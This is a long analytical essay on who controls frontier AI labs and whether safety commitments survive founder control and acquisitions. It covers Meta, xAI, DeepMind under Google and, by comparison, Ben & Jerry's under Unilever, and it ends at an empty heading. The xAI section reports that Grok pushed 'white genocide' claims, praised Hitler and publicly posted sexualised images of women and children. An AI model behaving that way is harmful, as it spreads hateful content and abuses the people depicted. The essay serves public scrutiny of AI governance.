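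Meta's Chief AI Officer approves each release and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for the assessments. When Meta adopted the framework, the Chief AI Officer was Alexandr Wang, who also led the lab that built Muse Spark. He was therefore responsible for delivering the model and could also decide whether it was safe enough to release. The board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no specific power to block a release, and the Future of Life Institute found no provision for an audit. Zuckerberg, who is both chairman and chief executive, has enough votes to replace the other directors.

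### Zuckerberg's reversal on open models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in a public letter that publishing weights was safer than keeping them secret, partly because outsiders could examine the models. He presented publishing them as Meta's long-term policy. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

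It is debatable whether this broke a safety commitment. If Zuckerberg's first argument was right, Meta has given up a safeguard. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, keeping the weights private is probably safer, since Meta can monitor how people use the model and fix problems. Meta also had a commercial reason to stop giving its best model to competitors. Nobody else at Meta had the votes to hold Zuckerberg to the old policy or to make him adopt the new one sooner.

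Other shareholders have tried to reduce Zuckerberg's power by regularly proposing at Meta's annual meeting that every share get one vote. These proposals always fail, and his 61% of the votes is enough to defeat them. Recent ones have typically won a little over a quarter of all votes, or about two-thirds of the votes he doesn't hold.

Employees, courts and governments can still put pressure on Meta. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticize Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which makes it harder for employees to warn the public. They also cite a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. The catastrophic-risk framework doesn't cover these harms, so Meta could comply with it fully and still release a product that harms children.

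### What xAI promised before SpaceX bought it

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation, similar to a public benefit corporation in Delaware, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI quietly ended this status in May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments. A year later, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI was still telling the court that it was a benefit corporation.

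Ending the status probably changed little in practice, because hardly anyone can enforce such a duty. But xAI abandoned a public commitment without announcing it, and its court filings gave the wrong impression.

By the Seoul deadline, xAI had published only a draft framework, which applied to future models it had not begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months but did not publish the final one until August 20, 2025. In July, while the framework was overdue, xAI released Grok 4, its new flagship model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to share such results. xAI published the card six weeks after the release.

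The draft set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and that the final version omitted those limits. The limits may have been badly designed, or xAI may have removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment when a company doesn't explain its changes.

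The final framework contains some numerical limits, which most labs avoid. One requires a lying rate below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI could still release a model that failed, because it reserves the right to decide that a release's benefits outweigh the risks a test has identified. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI names nobody as responsible for release decisions and no body to oversee them. When a lab doesn't say who decides, its controlling founder seems most likely to.

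### Grok's failures and the company's response

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish these instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

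Two months later Grok praised Hitler. Musk had complained that Grok repeated what mainstream media said, and xAI had just instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could read this instruction because xAI had kept its promise to publish Grok's instructions. The promised review did not prevent the incident, because this time the change was part of the company's own update. A review can catch a rogue employee, but it is much less likely to stop a change that the founder wants. xAI removed the instruction, launched Grok 4 the next day and apologized later that week.

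In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly on X. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers referred to the mass generation of sexual images of children and gave xAI an F for current harms. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. Governments, rather than xAI's investors or directors, seem to have forced the change.

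### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, about three weeks after X announced the new restrictions. It paid in stock and valued xAI at roughly $250 billion. By July the lab was releasing models, including Grok 4.5, under the name SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Musk owns 42% of the equity, according to Fortune. His share of the vote depends on the date and method of counting. It was 85.1% in the May filing, according to investingLive (2026), because he held 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) puts it at more than 82% after the listing.

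Only Class B votes can remove Musk from his posts, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent, as Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April. He could keep control even after selling most of his stock. In a letter to SpaceX, the investor association CII (2026) objected that Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk holds about 94% of the Class B shares. If the shares he sold became Class A shares, as is usual, he could sell 87 of every 94 and still hold a majority of Class B. At Meta, by contrast, the two classes elect directors together, so Zuckerberg would lose his majority if his stake fell below roughly 9%.

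Musk could sell shares and become much less exposed to the consequences of his decisions about xAI while keeping the power to make them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) warns that if Musk, then 54, died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the people managing his trusts. The prospectus does not identify them.

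### How the labs' ratings compare

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has the most recent broad ratings. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

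Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores predate the 2026 rewrites of Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025.

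| Lab | Who controls it | Index score, December 2025 | Index score, July 2026 | Index grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit parent | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
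| xAI | Elon Musk | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two labs with a single controlling founder come last in both editions of the index. The pattern is weaker in Stelling and colleagues' scores, where Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind and also higher than Microsoft, which has no controller and scored 18%. Meta did well for describing in detail how a catastrophe might happen, while Google's wording was vaguer. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, xAI scored 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. But xAI had the lowest score of all twelve companies, 5%, for its plans to reduce the risks it identifies.

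Small differences in the index don't mean much. The grade for xAI's safety framework fell from D+ to D between the two editions, although xAI had not changed the document. The panel had gained a member, and the reviewers may also have raised their standards. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it had been only 0.07 points behind fourth place in December, and the two labs just above it lost points. The fall in xAI's overall score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is harder to explain by changes in the panel.

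The institute relies mostly on public information and can't check whether companies' reports are true. It also gives credit for answering its questionnaire, and in 2026 xAI failed to return it for the first time. A secretive but careful lab would therefore get a lower grade than it deserved. Secrecy about products has less effect on the institute's count of safety research, which lists 46 publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI.

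Even if the ratings were perfect, five labs would be too few to isolate the effect of founder control. If the order of the five were random, the two founder-controlled labs would still take the bottom two places one time in ten. It is also unclear which labs count as founder-controlled. Fortune (2026) points out that Alphabet has dual-class shares too, and its two founders together hold a majority of the votes. If Google DeepMind were counted as founder-controlled, the group's scores would range from 0.65 to 2.01.

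The labs also differ in other ways that affect their ratings. Meta and xAI both own social networks, where a model's failures reach a large audience that includes children, while Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses that want predictable software. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, the year Musk started xAI, so they have had longer to improve them. A new lab trying to catch up may also neglect safety, whoever controls it.

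### When the founder's opinion decides

Labs without a controlling founder have broken safety commitments too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of the whole voluntary system. Competition evidently puts pressure on safety commitments no matter who controls the company.

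The institute did not include xAI in that list, but xAI had little to weaken because its framework never committed it to pausing after a failed test. Judging labs only by how many promises they break would therefore favor those that promise least.

The founders' public statements about AI risk are a poor guide to their companies' safety records. In 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute now rates Musk's xAI lower than Zuckerberg's Meta.

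Musk may believe that the danger is a reason to run his own frontier lab, or that a model that avoids controversial claims is unsafe. He may also just want to win. Other shareholders can't find out which explanation is right by voting for a different policy.

Founder control explains why Meta's policy on open weights could depend on Zuckerberg's opinion. It can't by itself explain why the policy changed, since he had a majority of the votes both when Meta championed open weights and when it withheld them. xAI's policy could likewise depend on Musk's opinion. He could have finished the safety framework on time and kept the draft's limits on cyberattacks, even if every other investor had objected to the delay.

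## Does the autonomy promised to an acquired lab last?

Few buyers would accept a board with vetoes like those of the independent directors at The Times. Founders who sell a technology company more often get a promise that the buyer will leave them alone. The buyer usually has good reason to mean it, because interference can drive away the people it has just paid for. That reason may weaken once the buyer needs the technology for its main business.

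### Why buyers leave a company alone, and why they stop

A large company that buys a small technology firm wants the firm's researchers to keep inventing, which they tend to do best if nobody reorganizes them. It also wants to use their inventions in its products, which is easier if the researchers join its teams. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for Innovation*, call this the coordination-autonomy dilemma. They compared how likely acquired firms were to introduce new products after the sale, depending on whether the buyer had merged them into its organization or kept them separate.

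Merging most harmed firms that had not launched a product before the sale. It slowed the other firms too at first, but the effect wore off as their technology developed, and their longer-term output improved. Merging gradually did not solve the problem. The study advises buyers not to end a firm's independence while its researchers are doing their most exploratory work.

A buyer that followed this advice would leave a young research lab alone for years and absorb it once it had something to sell. Its founders might mistake those years of independence for proof that the promise would last.

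Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) argue in *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* that buyers merge acquired firms into their own, even though this can destroy the abilities they paid for, because the two sides' work is interdependent and has to be coordinated. Companies that already share enough knowledge can sometimes coordinate without merging. For example, a lab that trains the model behind its parent's search engine has to agree with the parent's product teams on release dates, costs and computing power, while a lab that mainly publishes papers needs little from them.

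Managers of an acquired firm can keep making their own decisions even when the firm's work is closely tied to the buyer's. Zaheer, Castañer and Souder (2013), in *Synergy Sources, Target Autonomy and Integration in Acquisitions*, surveyed 86 acquisitions and measured integration and autonomy separately, whereas most earlier research had assumed that more of one meant less of the other. Some acquired firms had a lot of both, mainly when the two companies had complementary strengths, as a drug laboratory and a sales force do. Managers had less autonomy if the buyer also did similar work, perhaps because it thought it could run the firm without them.

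None of these studies tracked whether companies kept their promises to the public. A lab could keep or drop its safety tests whether or not it stayed independent.

### WhatsApp under Facebook

In February 2014, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little information about their users. Koum assured users that WhatsApp would stay autonomous and that no ads would interrupt their conversations, and he joined Facebook's board. Facebook told the European Commission, which reviews large mergers, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically.

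In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to refuse the use of their data for ads. The European Commission found that matching users' accounts across the two services had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.6% of WhatsApp's announced price, for giving misleading information, but let the takeover stand.

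The founders' contract also gave them a financial safeguard. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that they could collect all their remaining Facebook shares at once if the company began making money from WhatsApp in ways they had not agreed to. Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring such plans. Acton left in September 2017 without contesting this, and gave up about $850 million in shares. Koum left the following year after disputes with Facebook over data and encryption, according to The Washington Post.

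A lawsuit would have made Acton richer without protecting anyone's data. The contract required Facebook to pay an amount it could afford if it broke the promise, but gave nobody the right to stop it from doing so.

Some of what WhatsApp's founders wanted survived the acquisition. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which prevents even WhatsApp from reading messages, in April 2016, when Facebook already owned it. Ads did not arrive until June 2025, in a tab separate from private chats. The promise about ads therefore lasted much longer than the separation between WhatsApp's data and Facebook's, possibly because Facebook's advertising business could use the data immediately.

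### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, which they also thought could be dangerous. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, so the founders could ask for commitments as well as money. Under the terms of the sale to Google in January 2014, Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and a board would oversee the safety and ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind would stay in London and direct its own research.

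The companies have not published the agreement. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the agreement gave the ethics board control of any future AGI, and that DeepMind's three founders sat on that board. If so, the founders kept power over what might be their most important creation, but only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and that power did little for them before then.

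Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, published in 2026, has the fullest account of the years that followed. Mallaby had extensive access to Hassabis, so the book may favor the founders' side. The safety board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, with Elon Musk as host. Google's leaders and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took part. The meeting was a failure, and the board did not meet again.

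Four months later Musk and Hoffman, who had learned about DeepMind's work in order to supervise it, were among the backers of OpenAI, which set out to compete with DeepMind. Musk did not trust Google with AGI and had served on its safety board. An oversight board needs members who understand the technology, and many of those people have their own plans for it. The terms of the sale evidently did not require Google to replace Musk and Hoffman and call another meeting.

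### Six years of negotiations

In the same month as the failed meeting, Google announced that it would reorganize under a new parent, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller companies. DeepMind's founders hoped their lab would become one of those companies, with more protection than the safety board had given it.

The proposed board would have had nine seats, three each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders. A majority would have taken five votes, so either DeepMind or Alphabet would have needed the support of at least two outsiders to overrule the other. But Google, as the sole owner, could have replaced the directors unless DeepMind's constitution prevented it.

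The founders then developed a more ambitious plan, to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" that would serve the world instead of its shareholders. No such legal form exists. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Sutskever and Brockman had objected to Musk's control of OpenAI for a similar reason, but DeepMind's founders were trying to take back control they had already sold.

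The founders also prepared to leave. Mallaby describes a plan to raise $5 billion for an exit, toward which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Outside money could not buy DeepMind unless Google agreed to sell, so the threat depended on how many researchers would follow the founders to a new lab. Those who left would have had to give up their code, their patents and Google's computers. DeepMind spent more than £700 million in 2019, so $5 billion would have paid for five or six years at that rate. It would have covered only a fraction of the bill once labs began to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power.

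Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015 and Alphabet's in 2019, objected that AI was central to Google. Alphabet could let a company that made balloons or contact lenses operate independently, but AI was changing search, translation and advertising, and Pichai did not want Google's best researchers working for somebody else. Google had also paid for DeepMind's research for years and, according to DeepMind's accounts, had written off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it.

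In April 2021 Hassabis told the staff that the talks were over, the Journal reported. The founders had asked for outsiders who could outvote Google, but after six years they got a board made up mostly of senior Google executives to review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

One part of DeepMind had lost its separate status by then. In 2016, while building an app to help British hospitals detect kidney injuries, DeepMind promised never to link patients' data with Google accounts, products or services, and appointed a panel of independent reviewers. In November 2018 it announced that the team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind told critics that the hospitals still controlled their data and had to agree before their contracts could move to Google. The hospitals kept these rights through the reorganization because the rights were their own, but DeepMind had created the review panel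 and could close it.

### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google worried that people would use it instead of searching the web. In February 2023 Alphabet moved DeepMind's costs from "Other Bets", its label for businesses with a less immediate effect, to corporate costs because its other businesses were using DeepMind's technology, according to Fortune (2023).

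Two months later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group. Google said the pace of progress was "faster than ever before" and that it expected the new unit to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis, who would run the unit, also presented the merger as a way to accelerate progress in a note to staff that Google DeepMind published. The new lab's main job was to produce Gemini.

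DeepMind kept a separate research organization for nine years after the sale, much longer than WhatsApp kept its data separate. The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 ended that separation but gave Hassabis more power. He had been running a lab whose ideas Google could use or ignore, and he became responsible for Google's most important AI models, including work that Google Brain had done without him. Zaheer and colleagues found the same combination of close integration and considerable freedom for managers at some acquired firms.

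Google at first moved safety work toward the lab as well. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group. Google argued that the changes would clarify who was accountable at each stage of development.

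### The end of the weapons pledge

DeepMind's sale terms covered only DeepMind's technology. Google made a wider promise in 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. It adopted AI Principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The pledge was a company policy, and Google removed it in February 2025. Hassabis announced the revised policy in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had insisted on a military ban when he sold DeepMind, so he had either changed his mind or decided not to oppose his employer in public. The argument is a serious one, because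 a country that refuses to use AI in its defense may be less safe if its enemies use it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

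The agreement contains some limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, and calls for appropriate human oversight and control, according to BBC reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, dismissed the restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". How much they restrain the Pentagon depends on who decides what oversight is appropriate, and Google can see little of what happens on a classified network.

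Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He resigned in June. Kirsch resigned in October, and so did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been on leave since Google signed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on Hassabis's recent proposals, calls the deal "a cautionary tale" and contrasts it with the conditions of the 2014 sale.

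A group of DeepMind's London staff started a union campaign in May to gain some formal power. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. Under British law, a union with enough support can compel an employer to negotiate, but only about pay, hours and holidays. Even if the campaign succeeds, Google could refuse to negotiate about military contracts.

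### The changes of August and September 2026

Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title in August, and staff were told the reason was speed. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a note that made a clear path to delivering Gemini the primary focus and included the line "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". By then, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

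*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers worry the separation between the lab and its parent is breaking down. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, partly because nobody had succeeded Hassabis as its chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, works in California. One engineer called the change a "small step" in a longer trend, and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

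Google rejects this description. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and many of the lab's other leaders would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Kavukcuoglu also comes from DeepMind, where he worked before Google bought it. But research autonomy is a narrower promise than the one in 2014. It covers what scientists study, not who may use the results or when a model is ready for release.

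Some of the engineers' other complaints, however, suggest that a struggling lab may need more direction from its owner. They found Hassabis remote compared with Sergey Brin, who worked closely with the Gemini teams, and they blamed the delays partly on Google's failure to prioritize coding. Still, investors did not seem eager for Hassabis to leave, since Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, according to Nolan.

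The 90-person AI responsibility team then moved to Google's global affairs organization in early September, although in 2024 Google had wanted such teams near the models. Staff feared losing their independence and their access to the models, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some asked to transfer elsewhere, and Google refused. Google denied that the move would weaken the team's work.

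Access is the easier of these worries to check. The change of department may matter little if the team still receives each new model weeks before release and can delay the release. But if the team needs the lab's permission to run a test, it has lost a freedom that Google considered important two years earlier. Either way, Google could make the change without outside approval.

### Weak promises or a valuable lab?

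Two common explanations for DeepMind's loss of independence are that its founders accepted promises nobody could enforce and that it became too valuable for any owner to leave alone. Other labs might avoid the first problem with a better contract, but a buyer who needs the technology badly enough may refuse to sign one.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A board to oversee safety (2014) | Unclear, because the agreement is unpublished | One meeting, in 2015 |
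| No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | At most the sellers, some of whom worked for Google | Pentagon deal covering Gemini, 2026 |
| No link between patients' data and Google (2016) | The hospitals, through their contracts | Team moved to Google; hospitals kept their contractual rights |
| No AI for weapons (2018) | Nobody outside Google | Google removed it in 2025 |
| Research autonomy (restated 2026) | Nobody outside Google | Still in place, according to Google |

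The table gives some support to the first explanation. The clearest rights that lasted belonged to hospitals, which Google did not own. Even if the military ban was a binding term of the sale, DeepMind's founders would have had to sue their employer to enforce it, and they had no financial loss for a court to compensate. DeepMind could not realistically sue, because its owner chooses its directors. The merger also makes it hard to say how much of Gemini counts as the technology the founders sold, because Gemini is the work of both DeepMind and the former Google Brain.

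But weak promises don't explain the timing, because nothing in the known terms would have stopped Google from absorbing DeepMind in 2015. Google left the lab alone through years of heavy losses, then refused to let it go when AI became central to Google's plans. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took closer control in 2026 when its flagship model was late. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri would expect this sequence, because the lab and the rest of Google depended on each other more each year.

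The similarity between the labs is a poorer guide to DeepMind's autonomy. Google Brain already existed in 2014, so Zaheer and colleagues' findings suggest that DeepMind should have had little autonomy from the beginning. Distance and the founders' ability to leave may have helped protect that autonomy. It also helped that Google did not yet need one large model that would take most of its computing power. Google could support two rival labs while each ran many small experiments, but the duplication became wasteful once both wanted to train the same kind of system.

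The second explanation fits the military ban less well, since Google could have kept Gemini at the center of its business without selling it to the Pentagon. Pressure from customers and rivals probably mattered more. On May 1, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals, although neither started out under a commercial parent. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Independence from a parent company was therefore not enough to make a lab refuse, but it left Anthropic's leaders free to do so, whereas DeepMind's leaders could only have asked Pichai to refuse for them.

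Google's growing need for the lab gave it a reason to take control, and it could do so without a fight in court because the promises were weak. Stronger terms can last even under a powerful owner. The Times directors' veto lasted 41 years, but the government had imposed it before the sale, while DeepMind's founders tried to get their protections afterwards. The founders had the most bargaining power in 2013, when they still owned shares and had more than one interested buyer. By the time they knew exactly what protection they wanted, Google owned the company and knew what it was worth.

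### What DeepMind gained by staying

The sale was arguably a success even though the promises failed. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, which few investors would have accepted from a lab with almost no products. Google's money and computers supported AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind made the predictions free for scientists to use. An independent DeepMind might have had to sell them, or drop the project for something more profitable.

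OpenAI's history supports this defense. The company stayed out of Tesla, then spent years raising money from investors who wanted a return. DeepMind would have faced similar pressure if it had left with $5 billion, perhaps within a few years. Even with an admirable constitution, a "global interest company" that had no money might have ended up depending on a single supplier of computing power, quite possibly Google.

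The argument about influence is that Hassabis could do more for safety leading Google's AI work than leading a smaller lab outside it. After the merger, DeepMind's safety framework applied to models that Google offered to hundreds of millions of people. Hassabis could speak to Pichai directly and knew about problems before any outside critic did. A separate lab that published the same framework couldn't have made Google follow it.

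Influence of this kind is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely hear about bad decisions that someone talked the company out of. The public record is mixed. Google signed the Pentagon deal in April 2026, while Hassabis was still chief executive, and restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon that September, after he had stepped back. He may have argued against the deal and lost, or supported it.

Unlike a power reserved to an office, influence also does not pass automatically to a successor. Kavukcuoglu took over management of the lab from Hassabis, but not his twelve years of dealings with Google's leaders or the reputation that made it awkward to overrule him. If Kavukcuoglu left too, Pichai could choose a successor who cared less about safety, and no known term of the 2014 sale would prevent it.

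Hassabis has turned to rules from outside the company. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he wants a standards body within the American government to oversee every company that produces frontier models. He would base it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could bind Google without its consent, which DeepMind's founders could not do in six years of negotiations.

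## Can an independent board protect a mission after a sale?

DeepMind's founders spent six years trying to get a board on which outsiders could outvote Google. Ben & Jerry's got an even more independent board when Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000. Nine of its eleven directors answered to one another rather than to Unilever, and the board had authority over the company's social mission. The arrangement worked without open conflict for about twenty years. Then the directors and Unilever fell out over Israel, and by early 2026 none of the independent directors was left.

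Mission drift is the gradual replacement of a company's founding purpose by other aims, usually profit. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, Elise-Aimee van den Hoek (2025) argues that it is inevitable for socially minded companies under ordinary shareholder governance. The article, a student note in New York University's law and business journal, is mainly a study of Ben & Jerry's, with Craigslist and OpenAI for comparison. It also cites a statistical study of mergers by Bereskin and colleagues, who found that companies with similar social responsibility policies were more likely to merge and changed those policies less afterwards.

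A mission may therefore be safer with a like-minded buyer, though two companies that already agree also have less to change. Bereskin and colleagues studied mergers in general, so their finding is weak evidence about small mission-led companies and no evidence about whether an independent board helps. Too few companies have had such a board to test its effect statistically, so the evidence comes from individual cases, of which Ben & Jerry's is the best documented.

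### Why Ben & Jerry's sold

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. It went public in 1984 with an offering open only to Vermont residents, and the founders kept control through dual-class shares, according to Fried and Reiter. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, while Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 to take the company private. The board approved Unilever's offer in April 2000.

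In a 2012 article, *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's*, the law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz dispute the popular account that the law forced the directors to take the most money. Vermont's statute supports them. Since 1998 it had expressly allowed directors of public companies to consider employees, suppliers and the community, and the possibility that a company's interests "may be best served by the continued independence of the corporation". The board could have cited this to turn Unilever down or to accept Cohen's lower bid. If the founders' extra votes still gave them control in 2000, they could also have voted against the merger as shareholders.

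The right to refuse a sale does little to reassure a director who expects a lawsuit, and a low share price makes refusing harder. Page and Katz, as van den Hoek quotes them, conclude that "financial success is essential to staying in control". Founder control had protected the mission from investors for sixteen years, but it did not prevent a sale once the company was struggling and a rich buyer appeared.

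Delaware law now gives mission-led companies clearer protection in a sale. Delaware boards must normally get shareholders the best price when they sell control. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) reports that this duty does not bind directors of public benefit corporations, who must balance price against the mission. The board of an AI lab with that status could therefore accept a lower price from a more careful buyer, but it could also choose the highest bidder.

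### What Unilever agreed to

Ben & Jerry's insisted that any buyer recognize its social mission and set up an independent board to oversee it. Fried and Reiter and van den Hoek describe the terms.

| Matter | Independent directors or their board | Unilever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seats | Nine of eleven; the nine choose their successors, and only a majority of them can have one removed | Two, one of them for the chief executive |
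| Social mission | "Primary responsibility" for preserving and extending it | Must not prevent the board from doing its job |
| Brand | Can block a license or other use of the trademark that a majority reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity | No final say |
| Finance and operations | No authority | Full authority, along with everything else the agreement does not give the board |
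| Chief executive | A right to be consulted | Appoints and removes |
| Charity | Divides the annual donations | Had to keep them going for at least ten years, at $1.1 million a year |

The agreement left the boundary between the brand and operations unclear. If the directors decide that selling ice cream somewhere is against the company's values, their decision concerns both the brand and where the business operates. Van den Hoek notes that the agreement gave the two sides no guidance for resolving such conflicts. The agreement also allowed the mission to "evolve" as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history, but the two sides could disagree about what that history was.

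If Unilever broke the agreement, Ben & Jerry's had the right to seek a court order to stop it. But Unilever appointed the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, and it was unclear whether the independent directors could sue in the company's name without his consent.

### Twenty years of cooperation

Ben & Jerry's continued to campaign on climate change and racial justice under Unilever, though many people had expected Unilever to abandon the mission quickly. In 2017 it stopped serving two scoops of the same flavor in Australia until the country legalized same-sex marriage. Commentators praised the structure as a success.

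Most of this cost Unilever little and may have made it money. Jostein Solheim, who ran Ben & Jerry's after a career at Unilever, said that moving away from the company's commitment to social justice would have undermined the value of the acquisition. If customers buy the ice cream partly for its politics, a parent company has a commercial reason to tolerate them, and the board's formal powers may explain little of Unilever's tolerance.

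The best evidence that the powers mattered is a dispute in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that was important to the local economy. The board objected that this would be inconsistent with the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. The agreement left operational decisions such as factory closures to Unilever, so the directors had influence beyond their written powers. This account of the dispute is the board's own, from a later lawsuit. Fried and Reiter write that tensions were also frequent and that the directors at times considered suing.

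### The decision on Israel

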